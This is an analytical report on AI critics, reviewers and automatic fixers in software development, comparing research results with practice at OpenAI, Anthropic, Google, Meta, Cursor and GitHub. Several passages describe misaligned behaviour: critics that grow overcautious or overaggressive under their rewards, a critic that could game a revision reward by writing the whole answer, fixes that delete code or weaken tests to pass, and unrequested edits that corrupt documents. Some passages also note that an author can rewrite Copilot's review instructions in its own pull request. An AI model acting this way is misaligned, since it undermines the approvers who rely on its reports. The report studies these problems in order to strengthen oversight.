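A correct verdict does not guarantee a good critique. For *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), graduate students examined critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. In 26 percent of cases, the verdict was right but the critique was poor, for example because it rejected a wrong solution without finding the real error. The paper's test for critics, also called RealCritic, therefore scores a critique by whether the correction that follows it is right.

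But a correction can succeed for reasons unrelated to the critique. In RealCritic, the critic also writes the correction, so it could ignore its own objections and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues reviewed 100 responses and found that in 98 of them the critic criticized first and corrected afterwards, as required. This makes an obvious shortcut unlikely, but it does not show that the critique led to the correction.

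Grading errors can also make criticism look more effective than it is. OpenAI's o1-mini was the only one of six models whose average score rose when it criticized its own answers, by 3.3 points. Its biggest gain was on college mathematics, where its score rose from 20.1 to 44.1 percent. The other five models scored between 40 and 46 percent there on their first attempts, so the marking program may have failed to read many of o1-mini's first answers.

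One of Xi and colleagues' own results raises a similar doubt. They paired their critics with a stronger author, a version of DeepSeek-R1, on a test of university-level theorems. The author scored 21.6 percent alone and 29.0 percent with the critic trained by CTRL's method, even though that critic's verdicts were right only 21.3 percent of the time, about as often as if it had called every answer right. Critique-RL's critic gave correct verdicts 51.1 percent of the time, but the author scored only slightly higher with it, at 30.4 percent. Much of the improvement evidently did not depend on accurate verdicts and may have come just from giving the author a second attempt.

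Kim and colleagues tested the content of critiques by changing only the critique on a set of writing tasks, while keeping the first drafts, the reviser and the revision instructions the same. An AI evaluator gave the first drafts an average score of 72.33.

| Critique given to the reviser | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
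| Critique of this draft | +2.78 |

The critique's content did matter, since the right critique added 1.81 points to what the model gained by revising without one. But about a third of the total improvement needed no critique. A reward based only on the final text would credit the critic with that third too, and could penalize it for good advice that the author failed to carry out.

Kim and colleagues therefore trained the critic in the table's last row with a different reward, called TAIScore. An AI judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision, then checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the author followed it and whether that weakness improved. A critic trained only on how much the text improved produced a gain of 2.11 points, and one trained only on how good its critiques looked produced a gain of 1.90.

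This approach suits tasks with no answer key, but it brings back the problem of grading critiques, now with a model as the grader. When Kim and colleagues had a second model from another company score the same revisions, it agreed with the first judge on the best critique for 89.5 percent of prompts. Two AI judges can still make the same mistakes about writing quality. In a small test, human readers preferred the work of an author trained with the TAIScore critic's help to the original author's in 42 of 50 cases.

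### Separate rewards for judging and helping

Web pages offer a more objective test, because a program can click through a page and check what works. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained one model to write pages, criticize them and revise them. As critic, the model saw the page's code and its requirements but not the test results. They scored its judgement as follows:

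**Judgement = accuracy on failed requirements + accuracy on met requirements − 1**

A critic that marks every requirement as failed is right about the failed ones and wrong about the met ones, so it scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A critic that approves everything also scores 0. The formula therefore doesn't reward the one-sided habits that Xi and colleagues observed.

The helpfulness score is the average test score of three revisions made from the same critique, minus the original page's score. For the first 15 training updates, the critic's reward was its judgement score alone. After that, the reward was the helpfulness score plus 0.2 times the judgement score.

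| Reward for the critic | WebRise: first page → revised | WebGen-Bench: first page → revised |
|---|---|---|
| *No critique before revision* | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
| Judgement only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Judgement first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

Training judgement first gave the best final pages on both tests. Rewarding only helpfulness led to worse pages on WebRise than training the model to revise without any critique, but on WebGen-Bench it produced the largest improvement from first page to revision, 11.9 points.

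The staged method's lead came mostly from better first drafts of the pages. Its revisions added only 2.4 points on WebRise and 4.7 on WebGen-Bench. Since one model performed all three roles, learning to diagnose faults may have taught it to avoid them when writing. The experiment supports training judgement first, but it is weaker evidence that this order produces more useful critiques.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar separation to the author, the model that answers and has to judge whether criticism is justified. The model answered a science question and then received a stock reply that challenged the answer, supported it or asked for a check. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It lost 1 point for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong.

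With these rewards, a critic gets 1.6 points more for keeping a right answer than for losing it, and 1.1 more for fixing a wrong answer than for keeping it. Critique-RL's aggressive critic instead had more at stake on wrong answers, with a difference of 1 point compared with 0.2 on right ones.

On average across three science tests, a 9-billion-parameter model trained only to get the final answer right corrected 3.89 percent of its answers and spoiled 3.72 percent, so it gained almost nothing. Rewarding the four outcomes separately raised corrections to 7.54 percent and lowered spoiled answers to 3.33 percent. The complete system corrected 13.54 percent and spoiled 4.58 percent, but it also used a separately trained model to settle on the final answer. The stock replies did not identify specific faults, so Xu and colleagues tested whether an author can stand by its answer and recheck its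 work, not whether it can use detailed advice.

### Writing the diagnosis before the suggestion

Developers can also separate diagnosis from advice within the critique itself. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to review scientific papers in two tasks. The model first states what is wrong with a paper, then receives that diagnosis and suggests what to change, where and how. The training examples came from real peer reviews and authors' replies explaining how they would address each objection.

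The researchers compared this with training the same model on the same examples to produce the diagnosis and the suggestion together. On 200 cases, an AI judge rated the overall quality of the suggestions 2.76 out of 5 with joint training and 3.18 with separate tasks. Separate tasks also improved the match between diagnosis and suggestion, from 3.13 to 3.48. The diagnoses improved less, from 2.84 to 3.02.

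These gains come from separating the tasks, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing the diagnosis first. The judge, GPT-5.4, had also helped write the training examples, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether authors who followed the suggestions wrote better papers.

A separate diagnosis also lets the critic stop if it finds nothing wrong. When the researchers asked the fully trained model about weaknesses that a paper did not have, it made no claim in 78.3 percent of 360 cases. In the rest, it reported a weakness that the paper did not support.

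### How a critic can go wrong without editing

The critics in CTRL and Critique-RL could not change the author's work, so they had no edits to defend, but their rewards still affected what they reported. Taking away a critic's right to edit therefore does not prevent it from being too cautious or too aggressive. An approver who relies on a critic that is too cautious will miss real faults, and one who relies on a critic that is too aggressive will reject sound work.

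Rewarding a critic for successful revisions is especially unhelpful for faults that the author cannot fix. If every revision fails, an accurate warning earns the critic no more than praise would. An approver still needs that warning, because the right decision may be to reject the work. In CTRL, the critic learns nothing from such a case, because training compares each critique only with others of the same program. ActReview's test has a similar gap, because it includes only weaknesses that authors could address in their replies.

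A critic that can only comment may also cause large changes. On CodeContests, programs revised with CTRL's advice had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for programs revised after self-critique. Xie and colleagues suggest that these bigger changes may explain CTRL's better results. On LiveCodeBench, more programs passed after being revised with CTRL's advice, but more also ran out of time, 16.6 percent compared with 10.5 percent of the originals.

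In the extreme case, a critic could write the complete answer in its comment for the author to copy. If it were rewarded for correct revisions, it would score highly for doing this, even though it had in effect made the revision itself. The author could still refuse the change, but limiting the critic to comments would no longer keep criticism and revision separate.

The author's results may not show that a critic's judgement has got worse. In one of Xi and colleagues' tests, on multiple-choice algebra problems, the critic gave correct verdicts 68.2 percent of the time after the first stage of training. They then ran a version of the second stage that rewarded only correct revisions and did not penalize the critic for moving away from what it had learned in the first. The critic's verdict accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, while the author's score fell only from 54.7 to 53.5. A developer watching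 only the author's score would have seen a small drop, but an approver using the critic's verdicts would have been misled more often.

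## AI code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, an AI critic now reads nearly every pull request (a proposed change to the code), but the companies have described different ways of acting on what it finds. At OpenAI, the critic leaves comments and the programmer who wrote the change revises the code. On the Anthropic team that builds the coding agent Claude Code, Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before a person looks at them.

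### When a comment is worth making

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Unlike CriticGPT, which judged short programs, the reviewer can search all of a project's files and run code. With the same access, an ordinary GPT-5 model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than without it. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

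OpenAI wants the reviewer to make the comments that score highest on this formula:

**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose a correct warning about a serious bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The warning is then worth making if it is more than 21 percent likely to be right. If a correct warning saves only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Some correct comments aren't worth making, such as one about a typo in somebody's private notes.

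A reviewer that follows this rule will leave some real faults unreported. Trębacz and colleagues accept the lower recall because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often, and then it catches nothing. Teams can change the balance by giving the reviewer different instructions.

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, an automatic checker scores the model's attempts. The checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less than they do for the code reviewer OpenAI has released, because no developer has to read them. The checker can also use extra information about the task, while the released reviewer often has to work out what a developer intended from incomplete instructions. A model trained to score well with the checker may also pick up habits that annoy people, such as excessive caution. OpenAI therefore treats checking and reviewing as separate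 tasks, because a single system could do both badly.

The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46 percent led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of comments on pull requests written by people. The last two figures don't measure accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or people may put less effort into pull requests they didn't write.

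Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small computing budget, it found a large share of them, but as the budget shrank, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so a shared blind spot could explain the faster drop. The bugs in Codex's code may also have been harder to find. The test can't separate these explanations, and it leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed.

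Code authors often use Codex to make the changes its reviewer suggests. The same model can then write, criticize and fix the code, but a person decides which comments to act on.

### From comments to fixes at Anthropic

Anthropic's own reviewer, launched in March 2026, also left the final decision to people. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. The reviewer reported problems in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31 percent of those shorter than 50 lines.

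Since then, Anthropic has made it easier for Claude to act on its own findings. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains commands that give the critic different permissions, and Anthropic's course *AI in the PR review loop* describes another way to request a fix.

| What the developer does | What Claude does with a finding |
|---|---|
| Runs /code-review | Reports it to the developer |
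| Adds the option --comment | Posts it on the pull request |
| Tags Claude on a comment | Fixes that problem and adds the fix to the pull request |
| Adds the option --fix | Edits the developer's files |
| Runs /ship | Fixes the findings that it judges valid |

With /ship, Claude can open a pull request, review it, decide which of its own findings are right and fix those problems. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed tests and new comments. If the developer asks it to read another company's review bot, it checks that bot's comments against the code. An agent for approving changes is in beta.

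### One change on its way to users

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a longer process. Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's own code, and the team wants most pull requests to need at most one person, who can be the author. In the invented example below, Claude has written the path-checking program from the start of this report.

1. Claude runs the tests and other automatic checks. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh context and reports that a directory called /safedir-old would pass the check. Claude replaces the check with commonpath.
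2. Claude opens a pull request, and several agents look for bugs in parallel. One reports the symbolic link hole. Another objects that the program can't write to files.
3. Other agents vote on each finding. They keep the warning about links, reject the complaint about writing, and rank whatever is left by severity.
4. A separate security review looks for further problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge, so somebody has to deal with the link hole.
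5. A classifier estimates the risk of the change and asks for approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the program always need a person.
6. The automatic checks run again on the latest version of the main program. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the team can switch it off or revert it if something goes wrong.

The fresh context in step 1 should protect against self-attribution bias. The votes in step 3, like OpenAI's formula, are meant to stop false alarms before they reach a person.

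This process is stricter than the default settings of the product Anthropic sells. According to Anthropic's documentation, the product's findings do not approve or block a pull request, so a customer who wants them to has to add that rule.

### More merges and fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. The total number of reverts may still have risen, because doubling the merges and cutting the reverted share by 40 percent would result in 20 percent more reverts.

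These results suggest that the process as a whole can handle a rapid increase in code, but they don't isolate the effect of letting Claude fix its own findings. Better tests, the security review or staged releases could also have reduced reverts. The team may also have merged a larger share of small, safe changes, which are less likely to be reverted. Engineers can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, so some faults never lead to a revert. To isolate the effect of the fixes, the team could limit Claude to commenting on a random set of pull requests, then count the faults that later appear in that group and in the rest.

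### How often agents review their own code

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47 percent of respondents said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and 82 percent said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies worry about agents that check themselves.

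Public records show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents from January 2024 to April 2026. Only 8.8 percent had an AI review, but about 84 percent of those were reviewed by the product that wrote the code. GitHub's Copilot accounted for most of these. The figures do not show how often a model reviewed its own work, because two products can run on the same model and one product can use several.

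*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 12,975 agent-written pull requests that had been reviewed in popular projects. It found that 59 percent had reviews only from agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that three of the four products with enough data wrote 58 to 65 percent more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on others. They did not find that products review their own code more leniently. The difference came mainly from a few pull requests with many comments, and the code changes may have differed in size and difficulty.

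### The same model or a different one

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved the problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to return a complete final program, either the original or a corrected version. It therefore acted as both critic and reviser, and nobody had to approve its changes.

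| Author | Critic and reviser | Right before | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's programs, and Claude's review helped more than GPT-5.5's own. Claude's programs did not improve after its own review and became significantly worse after GPT-5.5's.

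This is partly because more of Claude's programs were correct to begin with, so GPT-5.5 had fewer to repair and more to break. If it had repaired and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, it would have repaired about 6 and broken about 8. The actual net loss was larger because it repaired fewer and broke more. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding a median with one that failed. Based on the cases they read, Xiang and colleagues suspect that helpful reviews make small repairs while harmful ones start from scratch, but they did not count how often each happened.

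Some of the gains may also come from formatting. One of Claude's repairs only removed marks around the code that had stopped the grading program from reading it.

Requiring the reviewer to return a program may have encouraged needless rewriting. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to first decide whether to change anything. They did not test a reviewer that only comments, so GPT-5.5's objections might have helped Claude if Claude had been free to reject the bad ones.

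In Song's experiment with planted errors, a mixed pair of reviewers caught more errors than two reviews by Claude. Individually, Claude scored higher on code and GPT-5.4 scored higher on technical tutorials. The scores are F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. On code that Claude had written, a fresh review by Claude scored 40.7 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 percent with the same instructions, and 37.2 percent when it could also see the original request. On the tutorials, Claude scored 24.5 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored about 41 percent with or without the request. These differences are uncertain because the experiment used only ten programs and ten tutorials.

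A different model can also raise false alarms of its own. Song attributed 9.4 percent of the false reports from other companies' models to the reviewer's own assumptions. Most of these were reports that a real feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist.

Second models look more useful in one developer's records. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every critic in Anthropic's process is Claude, so they can all share a blind spot. In paddo's own work, models from other companies reviewed changes after Claude had. They found at least one serious bug in 29 of 51 such reviews, including one that counted a refund twice. About a quarter of all their findings were wrong.

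paddo acknowledges that this is an anecdote. One large pull request produced 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews, so Claude may not have missed every bug. Claude also decided which findings were valid. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, but the log doesn't include one for comparison.

### What happens when a critic's fixes go in

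The newest controlled figures on fixes come from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, in which six models reviewed short programs. The false-rejection rates given earlier in this report, 10.6 percent for a verdict alone and 16.0 percent with an explanation and a fix, were too high because many of the programs labeled correct contained real bugs that the tests had missed. After correcting the labels, the paper reports rates of 3.7 and 5.9 percent.

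When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests 93.1 percent of the time, or 85.1 percent on the strictest tests. When they rejected a sound program, 28.9 percent of their edits broke it or would not run. Suppose 90 of 100 programs are right and a system accepts every fix. With these rates, the formula from the start of this report gives about 9 repairs and between 1 and 2 broken programs, so about 98 programs would be right afterwards. Automatic fixing would start to do net harm only if about 98 percent of the author's programs were already right.

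This is a much better result than that of GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude, but the programs were short and most of the bugs were easy for current models to find. The estimate of damage is also rough because it is based on only 121 edits.

The reviser's ability also matters. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue used separate agents to write code, review it and revise it based on the reviewer's comments. On harder tasks from real software projects, the review and revisions did not significantly change the average test score. Imbue then took 15 changes that already passed every test. The reviewer found something to improve in eight of them, usually missing tests, and the reviser broke one.

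Claude Sonnet, the weaker of the two models that fixed the code, changed more of it when the reviewer's comments were longer. It changed an average of 46 lines when given the reviewer's full explanation and 19 when given a summary. Claude Opus changed an average of 11 lines with the full explanation and 9 with the summary. In one case, Sonnet changed four lines in response to a summary and did no harm. When given the full explanation, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code went from passing 16 of 17 tests to passing 8.

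Imbue prevented the worst damage by telling the fixer that it could skip any problem it wasn't confident it could fix. A reviser that can decline bad advice, like Tanveer's mathematics author, does less harm. Claude has similar freedom under the /ship command, where it fixes only the findings it considers valid, but it is judging its own criticism.

### When the reviews don't stop

A critic that can always request another round may never finish. InfoQ reports in *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night. According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

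Further rounds of revision can break code that already works. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a model had to revise its code three times, whether or not the code already worked. With up-to-date records of how the program ran, 82.0 percent of the attempts were correct after the first revision, 67.3 percent after the second and 69.3 percent after the third. By then, the model had produced working code and then broken it in 16 percent of the attempts. When the model was told only whether the code passed or failed, the share of correct attempts stayed between 70 and 72 percent, so the detailed records led to a better first revision but larger losses afterwards. Stopping as soon as the code passed would have kept the early gains.

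Damage can also occur within the first three rounds. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked models as they repaired code that configures computer systems. For every 100 rounds of repair, a security check that had passed began to fail about 25 times. The rate was 22.8 in the first round and peaked at 29.5 in the third. Later rounds reversed 37 percent of these failures. A limit of three rounds would therefore prevent later damage but also some later corrections.

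A loop can also end because a fix passes an automatic check, even if the fix is bad. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a system called CORE. Human reviewers rejected 55 percent of the CORE revisions that had satisfied an automatic scanner. In another system, CodeCureAgent, a separate approver stopped 249 incorrect fixes.

*When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, by the security company Contrast Security, describes a trial in which the reviewers always had more complaints. An agent built a secure way for users to change their email address but left the old, insecure route open. The reviewers spotted this in the first round, but each gave an instruction that required different code. One told the agent to reject requests that used the old route, another to strip the address from them, and a third to ignore it.

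The agent chose to reject the requests. This broke other parts of the program, and the agent repaired that damage without closing the route. After three rounds, 37 findings were open, seven of them serious enough to block a release. A critic allowed to write the repair would at least have had to choose one solution, though it might have chosen the one that broke the program.

This was a single run, and the company says most of its other runs succeeded. It recommends handing the work to a person if the number of blocking findings does not fall from one round to the next.

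## Suggested fixes, unannounced changes and who answers for them

In many review tools, an AI writes a fix and a person decides whether to use it, which is a middle ground between a critic that can only comment and one whose edits nobody checks. Google and Meta have both published results from such systems. In both, a human reviewer, not the AI, criticizes a programmer's code. The AI turns the reviewer's comment into an edit, which the programmer applies or ignores.

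### Google: reviewers see the fix first

Google's programmers spend about an hour of active work on a code change between sending it for review and submitting it. To reduce that time, Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues trained a model on the company's past reviews to write the edits that reviewers ask for (*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, 2024).

In the first version, the model wrote its edit after the reviewer sent the comment, and the code's author had to click to see it. Some reviewers objected to a model interpreting their comments before they could see the result. They also worried about teaching, since new engineers at Google learn the company's habits through review. In the second version, the reviewer sees the edit while typing the comment and can reject it before it reaches the author.

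| Share of all reviewers' comments (%) | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model suggested an edit | 34.3 | 49.0 |
| Reviewer let the edit through | – | 33.1 |
| Author opened the edit | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Author applied the edit | 4.9 | 7.5 |

Reviewers stopped about a third of the edits in the second version, so Google could let the model make less certain suggestions. Google had first set the confidence threshold so that 70 percent of suggestions would be right, then lowered the target to 50 percent, and to 40 percent once reviewers could reject the bad ones. The second version also showed authors the edit without a click, so the reviewers don't account for all of the rise from 4.9 to 7.5 percent. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* later reported that programmers address over 8 percent of comments with AI help.

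If a reviewer neither accepts nor rejects a suggested edit, the author still sees it labeled "Reviewed". The label shows that the reviewer had a chance to object, but the reviewer may not have checked the edit. Before Google made the suggestions faster, many reviewers had moved on to their next comment by the time an edit appeared.

### Meta: checking fixes takes reviewers' time

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials at Meta that measured the drawbacks of this kind of preview, using fixes written by GPT-4o. A fix appeared if it passed the automatic checks or if the reviewer approved it. In the first trial, reviewers and authors both saw the fixes. In the second, each fix was collapsed on the reviewer's screen unless the reviewer opened it. Both trials had a comparison group without AI fixes.

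| Compared with no AI fixes | Reviewers saw the fixes | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the change spent in review | +5.5%* | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7%* | +1.2% |
| Total time until the review closed | +3.0% | +0.3% |
| *Comments asking for a code change that authors resolved with an AI fix* | *10.7%* | *10.5%* |

(* Statistically significant.)

Reviewers told Maddila and colleagues that they felt they had to check every fix before approving the code. The researchers suggest that reviewers should probably not be responsible for fixing the author's code as well.

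Authors accepted about the same share of fixes in both trials, so the reviewers' extra work did not visibly change that share, though it may have changed which fixes were accepted. The trials did not count bugs, so they show how much time the checking takes but not whether it prevents mistakes. By collapsing the fixes, Meta may have saved time but lost a useful second check.

Meta then trained its own models on its past reviews. Authors used the models' fixes for 16.1 percent of the comments that asked for a code change, and for 19.8 percent with the larger training set. Google's 7.5 percent is a share of all comments, so it isn't directly comparable. Authors applied about 23 percent of the edits that reached them at Google and 29 percent at Meta. Some probably made a similar change by hand instead.

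*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes having an AI reviewer comment on the code and another agent write the fixes before any human reviewer sees it. The author would accept or reject each fix, and the human reviewer would see only the result. This might avoid the delay that Meta found, but only the author would see the fixes separately from the rest of the code.

### A reviewer that fixes what it finds

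Bugbot, a code reviewer sold by the software company Cursor, both criticizes code and fixes it. In February 2026, Cursor released a feature called Autofix, which starts agents that test the software on their own virtual machines and write fixes for the problems Bugbot reports. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix*, Bugbot posts a preview of the changes, which the user can merge with a command. Users can also change a setting to let Autofix add its changes directly, "with no interaction required".

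Kaplan reports in *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* that more than 35 percent of Autofix's changes have gone into users' pull requests. Cursor made this count itself and benefits from a high figure. The count is also a poor measure of how many fixes people judged correct. Someone may merge a bad fix or write their own version of a good one, and where a team allows direct changes, a fix can go in without anyone looking at it.

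Cursor also compares its reviewer, Bugbot, with competitors. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* reports the share of each product's comments that programmers had addressed by the time they merged the code. The share was 78 percent for Bugbot and between 31 and 63 percent for five other products. An AI judge decided which comments counted as addressed. Zhao treats the rest as false alarms, although programmers can also ignore a correct warning. The measure becomes even less informative once the reviewer makes its own changes, because a false alarm that leads to an automatic edit could count as addressed.

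### What else did the edit change?

A person who accepts a fix may not know everything it changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage models do when they edit documents for someone who does not check the results. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, programming and music notation.

The researchers gave models real documents and asked for an edit, then asked for the reverse edit in a new conversation. In one example, the model splits an organization's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it does both steps perfectly, the merged file matches the original ledger. Any difference in content is an error, so nobody has to write a correct answer. Each run had ten pairs of edits, or 20 edits in total.

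For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the documents by content rather than wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

The table shows the three best of the 19 models. A serious error is a pair of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious error within 2 edits (%) | Runs with a serious error within 20 edits (%) |
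|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9 | 55.2 |

Serious errors caused more than 80 percent of the damage each of these models did. Between these errors, the models often returned a document almost unharmed, so a user who checked a few edits and found nothing wrong could easily start to trust the rest. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced mistakes, which are probably harder to notice.

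These figures exaggerate the risk from a typical code fix. Most of the 19 models preserved Python programs almost perfectly. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the average loss for Python at under 1 percent and describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. Many of the tasks reorganize a whole document, which the researchers found caused more errors than local changes. Damage also increased with length. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. A critic that replaces two lines of Python is therefore much less likely to cause such damage than one that rewrites a long report.

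File-editing tools did not help, although they let a model change one passage without writing out the whole document again. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with them and 71.5 without. The tools were basic, and better ones might help.

The test also can't distinguish an unrequested change from a requested one done badly. If a payment disappears from the ledger, the model may have dropped it while sorting or altered something it should have left alone. Newer models may do better, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

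Good results on Python do not show that models leave working code alone when they fix a fault. In Imbue's experiment, a long review led a weaker model to make widespread changes that broke code.

### How to catch unannounced changes

Three common safeguards can expose changes that nobody asked for, but each has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A list of differences between the old and new versions | Every line that the reviser added, removed or altered | Faults in lines that stayed the same, and small errors among many changes |
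| One edit for each finding | Changes that don't match any reported fault | Harm within the edit itself, and fixes that conflict with each other |
| Running the tests again | New failures in anything the tests cover | New failures in anything else |

The path-checking program from the start of this report shows why one safeguard isn't enough. Suppose the critic switches to commonpath and also changes the error the program raises. A list of differences would show both changes, but it wouldn't draw attention to the unchanged call to abspath, which leaves the symbolic link hole open. A test with a directory called /safedir-old would pass, and only a test with a symbolic link would reveal the hole. Neither test would detect the new error unless it checked for the old one.

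Lists of differences work best for small edits. When a model reorganizes a document, almost every line may appear as a change, even if the content is the same. Comparing the content would be more useful, but someone has to build that comparison for each kind of document. Laban and colleagues found that general-purpose comparisons were a poor substitute. Even the best of them, including GPT-5.4's judgment of similarity, explained at most 25 percent of the variation in their specialized scores. Asking another model whether anything important has changed is therefore not a reliable check.

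Google's system produces one edit for each comment because programmers preferred to know which comment an edit addressed. It discards edits more than five lines away from the comment, which reduced the share of opened edits that programmers marked as bad from 8.5 to 6.7 percent. It also discards edits that only delete code, because the model sometimes "resolved" a comment by removing the code it referred to. Deletion is occasionally the right fix, so this filter blocks some good edits.

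Running the tests can be risky. On GitHub, automated workflows, including tests, may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, they don't run on changes by Copilot's coding agent until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this step, because waiting for approval slows down testing. A fix can also pass the tests by weakening them, which is another reason to read the list of differences.

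### Whose approval counts on GitHub

When Copilot writes or reviews a change, GitHub currently determines which approvals count based on who asked for the code and how administrators have set up the project.

| Situation | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|
| Copilot reviews a change under the default settings | No, because it leaves only comments |
| Copilot approves a change after administrators have allowed this | Yes |
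| Someone adds new code after Copilot's approval | No, because GitHub cancels the approval |
| A person approves a change that they asked Copilot to write | No, someone else has to approve it |

Even under the default settings, every Copilot review includes Copilot's assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. Administrators who let its approvals count can limit this to certain files, and GitHub describes the feature as a public preview. A team could accept Copilot's approval for documentation but require a person's for code that handles passwords. Cancelling an approval when the code changes keeps it from appearing to cover the new version.

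GitHub lets people approve pull requests they asked Copilot to write, but the last rule in the table keeps them from supplying the only required approval.

GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot could give full reviews to pull requests by its own coding agent. GitHub's guide to Copilot code review does not say whether Copilot's approval can count on those pull requests. If it can, Copilot could supply an approval for its own code that the person who requested the code could not.

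Projects can give Copilot written instructions for its reviews. According to the guide, Copilot reads these instructions from the version of the project that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets the author of a change, whether a person or an AI, edit the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. A human approver should therefore check whether the instructions have changed before relying on Copilot's review.

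GitHub also offers two ways to keep a clearer record. When a user asks Copilot to fix something it found, the fix can go straight into the existing pull request or into a separate one. A separate pull request shows what the fix changed and who accepted it. Since August, anyone who closes one of Copilot's comments can also mark it as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". These labels separate false alarms from correct warnings that the team decided to ignore, which Cursor's count does not do.

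### Why auditors may not keep the books

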